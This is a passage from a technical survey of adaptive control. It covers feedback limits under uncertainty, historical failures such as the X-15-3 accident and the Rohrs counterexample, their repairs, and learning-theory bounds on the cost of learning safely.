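At p = ½, each value is effectively a fresh draw with variance (a₁ − a₂)²/4. The condition again requires a variance below 1, so the gap between the two values must be less than 2. Adaptation helps more when the plant changes less often. At p = 0.01, the plant usually stays the same for about a hundred steps, and feedback can handle a gap of about 10.

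Whether a guarantee is possible also depends on which property it covers. In the example with σ² = 1.21, no controller can keep the mean square bounded. But if a(t) is Gaussian, the best mean-square controller shrinks the state by about 42% in a typical step, and almost every run converges to zero. The mean square still grows without bound because of extremely rare runs.

Nonlinear controllers can sometimes stabilize systems that no linear controller can. In *When Multiplicative Noise Stymies Control*, Ding, Peres and colleagues (2016) studied a system that multiplies its state by a known factor a at each step, with a sensor whose reading is the true state times random noise. If the noise has mean 1 and variance 1, the best linear controller keeps the state's mean square bounded for a up to √2. A nonlinear controller that remembers one previous reading can keep it bounded at a = √2 + 0.0016.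 With mean-zero noise, a nonlinear controller with memory can tolerate some growth, while no linear controller can tolerate any. Ding and colleagues also prove that for Gaussian noise with mean 1, every controller fails when a is above some finite value, and the probability that the state is within any given bound goes to zero.

### An unknown function

Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, considered a plant whose behaviour is almost completely unknown:

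y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1).

The noise w is bounded, but the controller doesn't know the bound. All it knows about f is that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| + c

for some constant c, which it doesn't know either. L limits how steep the function can be over long distances. The controller may be any causal rule, however complicated. Xie and Guo prove that one controller can keep every plant in this class bounded if L is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91. At or above that value, every controller fails on some plant in the class.

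Their successful controller learns by remembering. In state y(t), it looks up the closest state it has visited before and assumes that f has the same value here as it had there. It then picks the command that would, on this assumption, send the plant to the middle of the range of states visited so far. (Once its estimates are good enough, it follows a chosen target instead.)

The threshold comes from how fast that range can widen. Ignore the noise and the constant c, and suppose that y(t) lies a distance d outside the earlier range. The estimate of f is wrong by at most Ld, so the next state lands within Ld of the middle. If the range now has width R, the next state can lie at most Ld − R/2 outside it. Since d is the amount by which the range last widened, successive widths satisfy at worst

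R(n+1) = (L + ½) R(n) − L R(n−1).

The roots of λ² − (L + ½)λ + L determine how this recursion behaves. Above the threshold, they are real and greater than 1, so the width can grow geometrically forever. Just below it, they are complex, so the solution oscillates and would eventually decrease. Since the range of visited states can't shrink, the widening has to stop. Iterating the recursion from two states one unit apart gives these widths.

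| Slope limit L | Greatest width the recursion allows |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 2.5 | 42 |
| 2.8 | About 6,700 |
| 2.9 | About 900 billion |
| 3 | Unlimited |

A proof that the state stays bounded is therefore almost useless well before L reaches 2.91. Anyone relying on one for safety would also need to know how large the bound is.

To prove that every controller fails above the threshold, Xie and Guo construct a bad plant step by step. Whenever the state reaches new territory, the slope condition still allows a range of values for f there, and they pick the one that pushes the next state further out. Joining the chosen points with straight lines gives a function in the class. This construction works whatever the controller does, so cleverer probing can't prevent the failure.

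Adaptation makes a large difference below the threshold. A fixed linear rule u = −ky has to handle both f(y) = Ly and f(y) = −Ly, and the resulting systems have slopes L − k and −L − k. At least one of these slopes has magnitude L or more, so the rule fails on some plant once L reaches 1. The controller that keeps learning works for slopes almost three times as steep, so in this problem more adaptivity extends the guarantee to more plants.

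Prior knowledge raises the threshold further. Xie and Guo consider a designer who knows that f is symmetric, so each observation reveals the function at two points. The recursion becomes R(n+1) = L R(n) − L R(n−1), where R is now the largest distance from zero, and the threshold rises to 4. The sampling rate matters too. For a continuous-time plant dx/dt = f(x) + u with |f(x)| ≤ L|x| + c, measured every h seconds, Guo's survey reports that feedback can stabilise the whole class if Lh is below ln 4, about 1.39, and that no feedback can if Lh is above 7.53. With L at 10 per second, sampling every 0.13 seconds is fast enough and sampling every 0.8 seconds is too slow.

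Adaptation helps much less in high dimensions. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, proves that a sharp threshold on the slope limit L exists for states with any number of components and never rises as components are added. The threshold is at least 1.4 for two components, below 1.141 for a hundred and below 1.01975 for a thousand. In one dimension, the state can reach new values only beyond the two ends of the range it has covered, but in a thousand it can move in many directions where no past state is close. The state stays bounded without any control when L is below 1. If a designer knows only the slope limit of a plant with a thousand variables, even the best possible adaptation therefore raises the tolerable slope by less than 2%.

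Still, the threshold is above 1 in every finite dimension, and Liu shows that a single controller works for all slopes below it without knowing L. Most engineering problems also have far more structure than this worst case, since the designer knows the form of the equations and is missing only a few numbers.

### One unknown number

Even a single missing number can defeat all feedback if the plant is nonlinear enough. Guo considers

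y(t+1) = θ f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1),

where the controller knows the function f but not the constant θ, and w is Gaussian noise. For large y, f grows like y^b. If b is below 4, a standard adaptive controller that estimates θ by least squares keeps the plant stable, and its total excess squared error grows only like the logarithm of time. If b is 4 or more, then under any controller there is a positive probability that the state runs off to infinity faster than exponentially.

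The number 4 looks arbitrary, but a rough calculation explains it. When the plant responds to a state of size Y, noise of size 1 blurs a response proportional to Y^b, so the controller learns θ to within about 1/Y^b. If the next state has size Y′, this error leaves about (Y′/Y)^b of the plant's motion uncancelled. Writing z for the logarithm of the state's size gives

z(t+1) = b (z(t) − z(t−1)).

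The quadratic λ² − bλ + b has real roots only when b is at least 4. For those values of b, z can grow geometrically, which makes the state grow faster than exponentially.

Guo notes that the failing controller's estimates of θ still converge to the true value, but the nonlinearity amplifies the remaining error faster than the estimates improve. Without noise the problem would be trivial for any b, because one informative observation would reveal θ. Li and Xie, in *On Robust Stability of Discrete-Time Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, find the same threshold of 4 for bounded noise, so the threshold doesn't depend on the noise being Gaussian.

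More unknown parameters make the plant harder to stabilise. With two terms, θ₁y³ + θ₂y², Guo's criterion is that no feedback can stabilise the plant if z³ − 3z² + z + 2 is negative somewhere between 1 and 3. It is about −0.09 at z = 1.8, so feedback fails, although an adaptive controller could handle either term alone. With enough unknown parameters, feedback fails in general for any leading exponent above 1.

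These growth limits depend on the controller acting in discrete steps, and so come partly from the wait between one correction and the next. Xie and Guo point out that engineers can design globally stable adaptive controllers for continuous-time plants with faster-than-linear growth, but not for discrete-time plants in general.

### An adaptive controller for the X-29

Lavretsky and Wise return to Stein's aircraft with an adaptive design in *Bode's Integral Theorem and Flight Control*. They first extend Bode's integral to plants with several inputs and outputs, with no condition on how fast the loop gain falls off. The integral is then a difference between the eigenvalues of the plant before and after feedback, much like the single-loop formula in the previous section. They then design a baseline feedback controller and add a direct adaptive part, which adjusts the control gains without first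 estimating the aircraft's parameters. They simulate the combination using NASA's data on the X-29A.

While the adaptive gains are changing, the eigenvalue formula applies only to the baseline controller, but the entropy law applies to the whole loop, provided the aircraft itself behaves linearly. The minimum it sets depends on the aircraft's unstable modes, and adaptation neither lowers nor raises it.

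The same reasoning applies to the thresholds, which limit how much uncertainty any feedback can handle. A tradeoff between adaptivity and guaranteed safety would mean that some fixed controller offers a guarantee that no adaptive one can match. Theorems about all causal controllers can't establish this, because they restrict fixed controllers at least as much. If a plant is beyond the threshold, making the controller less adaptive won't help. The designer has to learn more about the plant in advance, measure it better or act on it more often.

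## Simulations and flight records: how adaptive controllers failed and were repaired

No feedback can control plants beyond the thresholds in the previous section. Adaptive controllers have also failed on much easier plants, including one that a simple fixed controller handles well. Most of these failures trace to a particular adjustment rule or to an assumption in its stability proof, so engineers could look for repairs.

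### A reference model and an adjustment rule

In model-reference adaptive control, the designer specifies a reference model, a simulated system that responds to commands as the plant should. The controller runs this model alongside the plant and measures the tracking error, the gap between their outputs. An adjustment rule then changes the controller's gains to shrink the error.

Suppose the designer believes that the plant obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u and wants it to behave like

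dyₘ/dt = −3yₘ + 3r,

where r is the command. With the controller u = k_y y + k_r r, the plant matches the reference model exactly when k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5. A designer who trusted the numbers 1 and 2 would simply fix these gains. An adaptive controller can start from other gains and move them according to

dk_y/dt = −γ e y, dk_r/dt = −γ e r,

where e = y − yₘ is the tracking error and γ sets the speed of adaptation. The stability proof combines the error and the distance of the gains from their ideal values into one quantity:

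V = e²/2 + [(k_y + 1)² + (k_r − 1.5)²]/γ.

Differentiating V and substituting the equations above gives dV/dt = −3e². V can never grow, so the error and the gains stay bounded, and for bounded commands the error goes to zero.

The adjustment rule doesn't contain the numbers 1 and 2, so the same proof covers the plant dy/dt = ay + bu for any a, any positive b and any adaptation speed. Any fixed gain fails if a is large enough, so under the proof's assumptions the adaptive controller has the stronger guarantee.

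### The MIT rule

The MIT rule had no such proof. It changes a parameter θ at a rate proportional to −e ∂e/∂θ, where e is the error and ∂e/∂θ is the effect that a small, lasting change in θ would have on it. The rule therefore assumes that θ stays constant long enough for the plant to respond.

A small example shows what happens when it does not. Suppose the plant obeys y″ + y′ + y = θr and the reference model is the same equation with θ = 1. The derivative ∂e/∂θ then equals yₘ, so the rule becomes dθ/dt = −γ e yₘ. For a constant command r, the characteristic polynomial of the whole loop is

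s³ + s² + s + γr²,

which is stable only if γr² is below 1. With γ = 0.1, the loop is stable for a command of 3 and unstable for a command of 4. An engineer who tuned γ on small commands would get little warning.

Dividing the rule by 1 + yₘ² fixes this example for constant commands of any size, provided γ is below 1, but it slows adaptation when signals are large. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) reviews methods whose defects were not obvious at first, including this rule and its "unpredictable failure", and argues that practitioners had good reason to distrust adaptive control.

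### The X-15-3 accident

The X-15 rocket planes made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. Their response to the controls changed so much with speed and altitude that no single gain suited a whole flight. Two of the three aircraft had a conventional fixed-gain system to help the pilot. The third, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstructed how the MH-96 worked. It fed back the difference between the aircraft's rotation rates and those of a reference model, but used a different signal to adjust its gains. A gain changer filtered the controller's output to isolate the frequencies at which the loop would begin to oscillate. It raised the gain when the filtered signal was below a fixed threshold and lowered it when the signal was above. This kept the gain close to the highest value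 at which the loop was stable.

This gave a nearly uniform response across very different flight conditions, and the designers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry. But the design gave up stability margin to improve performance, and it had no proof of stability.

On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 to 266,000 feet. During the climb, an electrical disturbance at about 85,000 feet slightly degraded the controls, and Adams switched to backups. A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre then went further than intended, and the aircraft's heading began to drift. At the top of the climb it was pointing 15 degrees to the right. It kept turning until it was flying sideways, then entered a spin at Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet but was left upside down in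 a Mach 4.7 dive. The MH-96 adaptive controller then went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, which prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet and Adams died.

Dydek and colleagues place the adaptive controller's limit cycle after Adams's recovery from the spin, so the oscillation can't have caused the wrong heading or the spin. It could well have taken away his last chance to pull out of the dive.

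Other causes had contributed earlier. Adams may have been suffering from vertigo, as other X-15 pilots had, and the ground controllers had no display of the aircraft's heading. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the accident board recommended installing one and screening future pilots for vertigo. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) attribute the accident to the control system's anomalous behaviour and to oversights in the design of the pilot-machine interface. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident that killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

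Dydek and colleagues put more weight on the controller's role. In their simulation, one of the two surfaces that control pitch and roll suddenly loses 80% of its effectiveness. The aircraft then drifts in heading, departs from its path near the top of the climb and spins, while the adaptive gain oscillates. When they replace the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the aircraft completes the manoeuvre despite the same failure. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller.

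That conclusion goes well beyond what the simulation showed. The 80% loss is an assumption about what the electrical disturbance might have done. The simulated wing-rocking was not excessive and the simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, so the model did not reproduce the sequence of events in which the real limit cycle mattered. The new controller also measured more variables and had a better fixed controller underneath its adaptive part, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these advantages from those of the adaptation. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) write more cautiously in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* that the interplay between controller and aircraft "might have led to" the crash.

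The accident is good evidence that an adaptive controller running at the edge of stability can remove a pilot's last chance to recover, but weak evidence about adaptation in general. A gain changer could find the edge and then back off by a fixed factor. This would reduce performance, and the gain changer would still have to approach the edge occasionally to find out where it had moved.

### The Rohrs counterexample

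By 1980, control theorists had stability proofs for a whole family of adaptive controllers. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested one of them on a plant almost identical to the first example in this section. The designer's model is again dy/dt = −y + 2u, or 2/(s + 1) as a transfer function, and the reference model is 3/(s + 3). The real plant is

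2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The second factor is the unmodelled dynamics. It settles about 15 times faster than the first and has almost no effect on slow signals, so most engineers would be willing to leave it out.

Leaving it out changes which feedback gains appear stable. In the designer's model, the loop stays stable however negative the feedback gain k_y becomes, but on the real plant it is stable only for a fixed k_y between −17.0 and 0.5. The ideal gain of −1 is well inside this range, and Rohrs and colleagues started the controller at −0.65, with k_r = 1.14 and γ = 1.

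The first test used the command 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t. At 16.1 radians per second, the real plant delays a sine wave by half a cycle, so an increase in the input arrives at the output as a decrease. The adjustment rule then corrects in the wrong direction. The oscillation and the gains grew steadily, and the system diverged within 20 seconds. The gains were still in the range where a fixed controller would have been stable. The system stayed stable with a command of 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t.

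A designer can avoid feeding such fast commands to the controller. The second kind of failure needs only a persistent disturbance in the measured output, and Rohrs and colleagues found it at every frequency they tried. The simplest case has a command of zero and a constant disturbance of 3. The reference model's output is then zero, so the tracking error equals the measured output z, and the rule for the feedback gain becomes

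dk_y/dt = −z².

A square is never negative, so the gain can move in only one direction. The feedback reduces the effect of the disturbance to z = 3/(1 − 2k_y) but never removes it, so the drift slows but does not stop. Solving the equation shows that k_y takes about 800 seconds to reach −17.0, where the loop becomes unstable.

For most of that time the output looked almost settled. In another run, with a command of 2 and the disturbance 0.5 sin 8t, the error appeared to have reached a steady oscillation while k_y was drifting towards instability, so a monitor that tracked only the error would have raised no alarm.

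A smaller disturbance only postpones the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so a constant disturbance of 0.3 would take about 22 hours to destabilise the loop. The first published version, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982), mistakenly reported that a constant disturbance of three millionths had done so, which by the equation above would take about 25 million years. In a draft of the later paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) thanked Bernie Cyr and Peter Kokotovic for finding errors in the simulations and used the much larger disturbances described here.

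### The broken assumption

The earlier proofs assumed that the designer knows the plant's relative degree, which is the number of its poles minus the number of its zeros. The designer's model has a relative degree of one, but the real plant's is three.

This matters because of how the proofs work. The adjustment rule multiplies the error by a signal, integrates the product, and multiplies the result by the signal again. If the signal and the error both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, with sizes c and a and a phase difference φ, the integral contains the term

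½ a c t cos φ,

which grows forever. Rohrs (1982), in *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, found such an infinite-gain element in every adaptive algorithm he examined and argued that it is generic to them.

An infinite gain inside a loop does not necessarily make the loop unstable. The stability proofs assumed that the rest of the loop never delays a sine wave by more than a quarter of a cycle, which ensures that the corrections always have the right sign, whatever their size. A plant with a relative degree of one can satisfy this condition, but real hardware almost never does, because its delays grow at high frequencies. The proofs therefore depended on the plant's behavior at the frequencies where models are least accurate.

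In 1982, Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be considered as serious practical alternatives to other methods ..." unless someone fixed their reaction to disturbances. By 1985 they accepted that engineers could use the algorithms with "safety nets", such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

The counterexample refutes a guarantee for a class of plants, but its plant is easy to control, and the adaptive loop did not have to fail on it. With the fixed controller u = (r − y) + ∫(r − y) dt, the plant follows constant commands exactly, and the loop has a phase margin of about 75 degrees and tolerates a 15-fold increase in gain.

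### Excitation and bursting

After the 1985 paper, the journal printed a reply by the control theorist Karl Åström, who argued that the infinite gain was only part of the explanation. When the command is constant, y settles at r, and the controller's output is (k_y + k_r)r. The measurements then determine only the sum of the two gains, which has to be 0.5. A disturbance can push k_y down and k_r up while their sum stays at 0.5, with hardly any effect on the output until k_y reaches its limit.

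Control theorists call a signal persistently exciting if, over every time window of some fixed length, it carries enough information to determine all the adjustable parameters. A constant signal can determine one parameter, and a sine wave can determine two. Åström's remedy was therefore to use a command containing a sine wave that is slow enough for the designer's model to be accurate and large enough to outweigh the disturbances.

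The choice of frequency matters a great deal. For any single sine wave, one can calculate the gains that make the real plant match the reference model exactly at that frequency.

| Frequency of the command (radians per second) | k_y | k_r | Factor by which k_y could grow before instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3 | 1.7 | 14 |
| 4 | −2.2 | 1.6 | 7.8 |
| 8 | −5.1 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 12 | −10.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
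| 16.1 | −17.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

A slow command leads to gains close to the designer's ideal and far from instability. As the command gets faster, the gains still fit the plant equally well at the command's frequency but leave less margin, and at 16.1 radians per second the gains that fit perfectly are exactly at the stability limit. All these commands are persistently exciting in the usual sense. Rohrs and colleagues similarly argued in their own defence that the inputs that destabilised their loop were exciting, so excitation helps only when enough of it is at low frequencies. They added that the modelling errors that excitation protects against may be extremely small.

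Lack of excitation can also destabilize a loop that has run well for a long time. While the output sits at its target, the signals carry little information, and noise moves the gains in directions that the measurements leave undetermined. Eventually the gains may reach a combination that makes the loop unstable, and the output begins to oscillate. A large oscillation provides enough information for the adjustment rule to bring the gains back to good values, but once the output settles, the drift starts again. Engineers call this bursting, and Anderson discusses it among the failures that surprised designers.

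An adaptive controller may not recover from a burst. In the Rohrs example with a command of zero, the oscillation increases z², which pushes k_y further in the wrong direction.

Åström mentions both ways to deal with an uninformative signal. The controller can add small probing movements, as in Feldbaum's dual control, which constantly disturb the output a little. Or it can stop adapting until the signal improves, following what Åström called the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data". Constant signals mathematically cannot determine two gains, so no adaptation rule can avoid this choice. But a controller that pauses its adaptation loses nothing until the plant changes, and the probing may be tiny if disturbances are small. The need for informative signals therefore constrains adaptation, but it doesn't set a fixed tradeoff between adaptivity and safety.

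### Slow adaptation

If the gains change much more slowly than the plant's other variables, one can average the effect of the signals over time and study the drift by itself. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, used this idea to find where stability ends. For a single adjustable gain and a periodic signal, their criterion is the sign of

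Σ Aₖ² Re H(jωₖ),

where Aₖ is the size of the signal's component at frequency ωₖ and H is the transfer function from an error in the gain to the tracking error. Re H is positive at frequencies where the loop's delay is less than a quarter of a cycle and negative just beyond them. If the sum is positive, sufficiently slow adaptation is stable, and if it is negative, slow adaptation is unstable.

The old proofs required Re H to be positive at every frequency. The new criterion requires only that the frequencies where Re H is positive outweigh those where it is negative, which real hardware can satisfy. For the gains in the table, the new criterion holds at every frequency below 16.1 radians per second, which agrees with the stable run at 8. Filtering out the frequencies where Re H is negative also helps.

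Kokotovic and colleagues point out that the gains can drift however slowly they adapt, even when the signal is persistently exciting, if too much of the signal lies in the bad range. Their theorem applies only near a settled solution and only when the loop is already stable without adaptation. A designer who relies on it therefore cannot use adaptation to stabilise an unstable plant, which was one of the technique's original attractions. The boundary between good and bad signals is exact for slow adaptation, but the theorem does not determine how much speed a designer must give up, because it shows that some low speed is safe without showing that higher speeds must fail.

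### Dead zones and leakage

The drift in the Rohrs example suggests more direct remedies. One is a dead zone, in which the controller stops adapting whenever the error is smaller than a chosen threshold. With a constant disturbance of 3 and a threshold of 0.5, k_y stops at −2.5, far from the limit of −17.0. The controller then leaves errors up to 0.5 uncorrected.

A narrower dead zone leaves a smaller error but lets the gain drift further. In this example, a threshold below about 0.086 would stop the drift only after the loop had become unstable. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how large the disturbances will be, and a disturbance larger than expected can restart the drift.

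Leakage, which engineers also call σ-modification, adds a term that constantly pulls the gains back towards zero:

dk_y/dt = −z² − σk_y.

With σ = 0.01 and the same disturbance, k_y settles at about −5.8. The pull continues even when there is no disturbance, so the gains can't stay at their ideal values and a small tracking error remains. A variant called e-modification makes the pull proportional to the size of the error, so it fades as tracking improves.

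Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, generalises from these cases that robust adaptive control gets its robustness by giving up perfect tracking. He also shows that as adaptation speeds up, the delay the standard rule can tolerate shrinks to zero. In one simulation, a delay of 0.002 seconds destabilised the standard controller. A modified rule with its own leakage parameter, ν, tolerated delays of up to 0.28 seconds at ν = 0.2, but its output settled at 1.5 when the command was 1.

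Nguyen applied the same rule to the Rohrs plant, where ν has to be at least 0.117 for stability. In the limit of very fast adaptation, his formulas give the following results.

| ν | Phase margin | Output for a constant command of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.117 | 0° | 0.97 |
| 0.426 | 45° | 0.90 |
| 1 | 78° | 0.80 |

Under Nguyen's adjustment rule, every increase in margin reduces accuracy. This tradeoff is a property of the rule rather than evidence of a conservation law, because other controllers for the same plant avoid it. The fixed controller described earlier, for example, has a margin of about 75 degrees and follows a constant command with no error. This comparison doesn't settle the harder question of whether some adaptive rule could avoid the tradeoff for every plant in a wide class.

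### Keeping the gains within limits

Projection restricts the gains to a set chosen in advance. When the adjustment rule would move a gain outside this set, the controller removes the outward part of the change. In the Rohrs example, a limit of −10 on k_y would stop the drift before it reached −17.0, however large or long the disturbance.

This repair narrows the range of plants the controller can handle. To make a plant dy/dt = ay + 2u match the reference model, k_y has to equal −(a + 3)/2, so limiting k_y to −10 excludes every plant with a above 17. If no such plant can occur, this restriction doesn't matter.

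Projecting the gains into a range where any fixed values would keep the loop stable does not by itself prove that the adaptive loop is stable. The first Rohrs simulation diverged while its gains were still inside that range, because changing the gains can itself destabilise the loop. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues supply a proof for linear plants whose variables the controller can all measure. They show that every signal stays bounded from any starting state of the plant, provided the unmodelled dynamics are weak enough. Earlier proofs for unmodelled dynamics also restricted the starting state.

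Their condition has a simple form when the plant and the unmodelled part are both first-order:

θ_max × (b/aₘ) × g < 1.

Here θ_max is the largest feedback gain that the projection allows, b is the strength of the actuator, aₘ is the speed of the reference model, and g is the strength of the unmodelled response compared with the modelled one. With b = 2 and aₘ = 3 as before, a gain limit of 1.5 allows g to be almost 1. Raising the limit to 15 lets the controller adapt to a much wider range of plants but reduces the allowed g to 0.1.

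This inequality is the closest result in this section to a law that trades adaptivity against guaranteed safety. If the range of adaptation is ten times wider, the proof covers only a tenth as much unmodelled response. The inequality doesn't include the speed of adaptation, so the theorem holds however fast the controller adapts, although bounded signals can still oscillate badly.

However, the inequality is only a sufficient condition for stability, and many loops that violate it are stable. It doesn't account for the direction or timing of the unmodelled response. For example, if a first-order unmodelled part acts in the same direction as the actuator, a fixed-gain loop is stable at arbitrarily high gain, even though high gains violate the inequality. Matsutani and colleagues note that their condition is particularly restrictive for time delays, where it essentially requires the plant to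 be stable without control. A sharper proof could guarantee stability with both more adaptation and more unmodelled dynamics.

Anderson points out that a model identified from data is valid only for a limited range of controllers, so a change that looks like an improvement according to the current model may destabilise the plant. Such proofs have to deal with this difficulty. The first-order model of the Rohrs plant, for example, is a good guide when k_y is near −1 and useless near −17. A controller that adapts a long way can thus leave the range that its data support. A designer can keep each change within that range and collect new data before the next one, which slows adaptation but need not limit how far it eventually goes.

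## Learning theory: what it costs to stay safe while learning

A controller that collects new data before each change has to learn while the plant is running, and some of what it tries will turn out badly. Learning theorists measure this by regret, the difference between the learner's total loss and the loss of the best rule it could have used from the start. Several of their theorems give lower bounds on regret, and a few relate it to safety. The best-known result with "conservation law" in its title is about prediction and is less relevant to safety than the title suggests.

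### Schaffer's law and no free lunch

In *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994), Schaffer proved that any learner that beats chance in some situations must do worse than chance, by the same total amount, in others. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021), Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this family of theorems with someone who predicts each morning, for three days, whether their oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier days went. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one.

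Whatever has happened so far, tomorrow's bowl is tasty in exactly half of the histories that remain, so any prediction is right in half of them. The same argument works for a learner that sorts examples into two classes, as long as we score it only on examples it did not see in training. This means that the difference in accuracy between any two learners, integrated over all possible ways of labelling the examples, is zero, as Harris (2001) states in *Information Gain Versus Gain Ratio*.

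This total is strictly conserved, but it counts every possible world equally. Suppose instead that each day's oatmeal is the same as the day before with probability 0.9. All eight histories are still possible, but a rule that predicts a repeat of yesterday is now wrong 23% of the time on average, and the opposite rule 77%.

Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted the theorem but argued that such a sum is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue more bluntly that weighting all worlds equally assumes past examples carry no information about new ones, so the theorem shows that all learners perform equally where learning is impossible.

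Real data have much more structure than this. At most one in about 500,000 random strings of bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues compressed the labels of most of the real datasets they tried by a wide margin. They also found that neural networks designed for images did well on tables of unrelated data, such as airline delays, because the networks favour simple patterns and the data contain them. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that if simpler worlds get more weight, some learners beat others on average.

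David Wolpert, who proved the original no-free-lunch theorems, answered this kind of objection by arguing that nobody can justify a non-uniform weighting without first assuming something about the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the uniform weighting needs a justification too. They still accept that every rule that works from data alone fails in some situation where another rule succeeds. This weaker theorem requires no weighting.

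None of this favours fixed rules over adaptive ones. The rule "always predict tasty" ignores experience, and averaged over all worlds, it does exactly as well as the cleverest learner.

*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) proves a more informative conservation law for kernel regression, a method that fits a smooth function to data and closely approximates very wide neural networks. The learnability of a target function is its overlap with the function the method learns. For the method's own natural building blocks, this runs from 0 (nothing learned) to 1 (fully learned). If the method fits its n training examples exactly, the learnabilities of any complete set of mutually independent (orthogonal) functions add up to n. This is because the method turns each target into a learned function by a linear operation whose outputs span n dimensions. Repeating the operation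 changes nothing, so its trace, which is the total learnability, equals its rank, n.

Their toy problem has ten input points on a circle and ten functions to learn. With four training examples, the ten learnabilities sum to 4 for every kernel, so a designer who makes one function easier to learn makes others harder. This resembles Bode's integral, but the tradeoff is between competence at different tasks and doesn't involve safety. A fifth example raises the total to 5.

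### Why good control hides what must be learned

The floor under regret in control comes from Feldbaum's conflict between probing a plant and keeping it steady. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, worked out its price for linear plants with random noise and a quadratic cost. With one state variable, such a plant is

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + w(t),

where the controller doesn't know a or b. Suppose it settles on u = −0.5x. A plant with a = 1 and b = 1 then halves its state at each step, apart from the noise. So does a plant with a = 1.1 and b = 1.2. No amount of data collected under this rule can distinguish the two, although their best controllers differ. To find out which plant it has, the controller must depart from the rule it currently thinks best.

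A rough calculation shows how much loss this adds. If the controller mixes random probing of variance p into its commands for T steps, the probing causes a loss of about pT. The squared error of its estimates falls to about 1/(pT), so acting on those estimates for T steps adds a loss of about 1/p. The sum pT + 1/p is smallest when p = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. That is 200 units over 10,000 steps and 2,000 over a million, so the average added loss per step falls from 0.02 to 0.002.

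Simchowitz and Foster prove that the optimal regret grows like √(d_u² d_x T), apart from logarithmic factors, for a plant with d_x state variables and d_u inputs. This rules out regret of order log T, which other researchers had conjectured was possible. The simple method of acting on current estimates and adding random noise achieves the optimal rate.

The bound covers every controller, including fixed ones. A fixed controller with a slightly wrong gain incurs the same extra loss at every step, so its regret grows in proportion to T. The √T regret comes from not knowing the plant, and refusing to learn usually leads to more regret. In the units of the rough calculation, a learner does better over 10,000 steps if the fixed controller loses more than 0.02 per step.

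### Start-up costs

Most algorithms with √T regret begin with a controller that already stabilises the plant. *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems* (Chen and Hazan, 2020) studies learners that have no such controller and get a single run with no resets. It proves that for every algorithm there is a plant on which regret is at least exponential in the size of the system, a measure that includes the number of dimensions. This holds even without disturbances.

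In Chen and Hazan's construction, the state grows exponentially before the controller has enough data to stop it. If the state doubles at every step and the controller needs 20 steps to learn how its inputs act, the state grows about a millionfold. They also give an efficient algorithm that nearly matches the lower bound. It first injects large inputs to identify the plant, then computes a stabilising controller, and only then optimises performance. The exponential term is added to the long-run regret only once, but the growth that causes it may destroy a physical plant.

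Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* that a system can be hard to learn to control when the inputs directly reach only a few parts of it. In their example, the input acts on the last variable in a chain, and each variable passes a fraction μ of its value to the next. The first variable never settles by itself, and the learner can stabilise it only after finding out whether the final link is positive or negative, because assuming the wrong sign makes the loop unstable.

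Their lower bound depends on the controllability index κ, the number of steps before an input can have influenced every variable. With a failure probability δ and average input energy σ², the number of samples N must satisfy

N σ² ≥ ½ (1/μ)^(2κ−2) ((1−μ)/μ)² ln(1/(3δ)).

For μ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and inputs of unit energy, the bound works out as follows.

| Controllability index κ | Fewest samples needed |
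|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | About 240 |
| 10 | About 250,000 |
| 20 | About 260 billion |

At a thousand measurements per second, the last row takes about eight years.

The left-hand side of the inequality multiplies the number of samples by the probing energy, which creates a trade-off that matters for safety. A designer who limits the probing inputs to a tenth of their former size needs a hundred times as many samples. Gentler probing is therefore slower, and no method can avoid the delay in this example.

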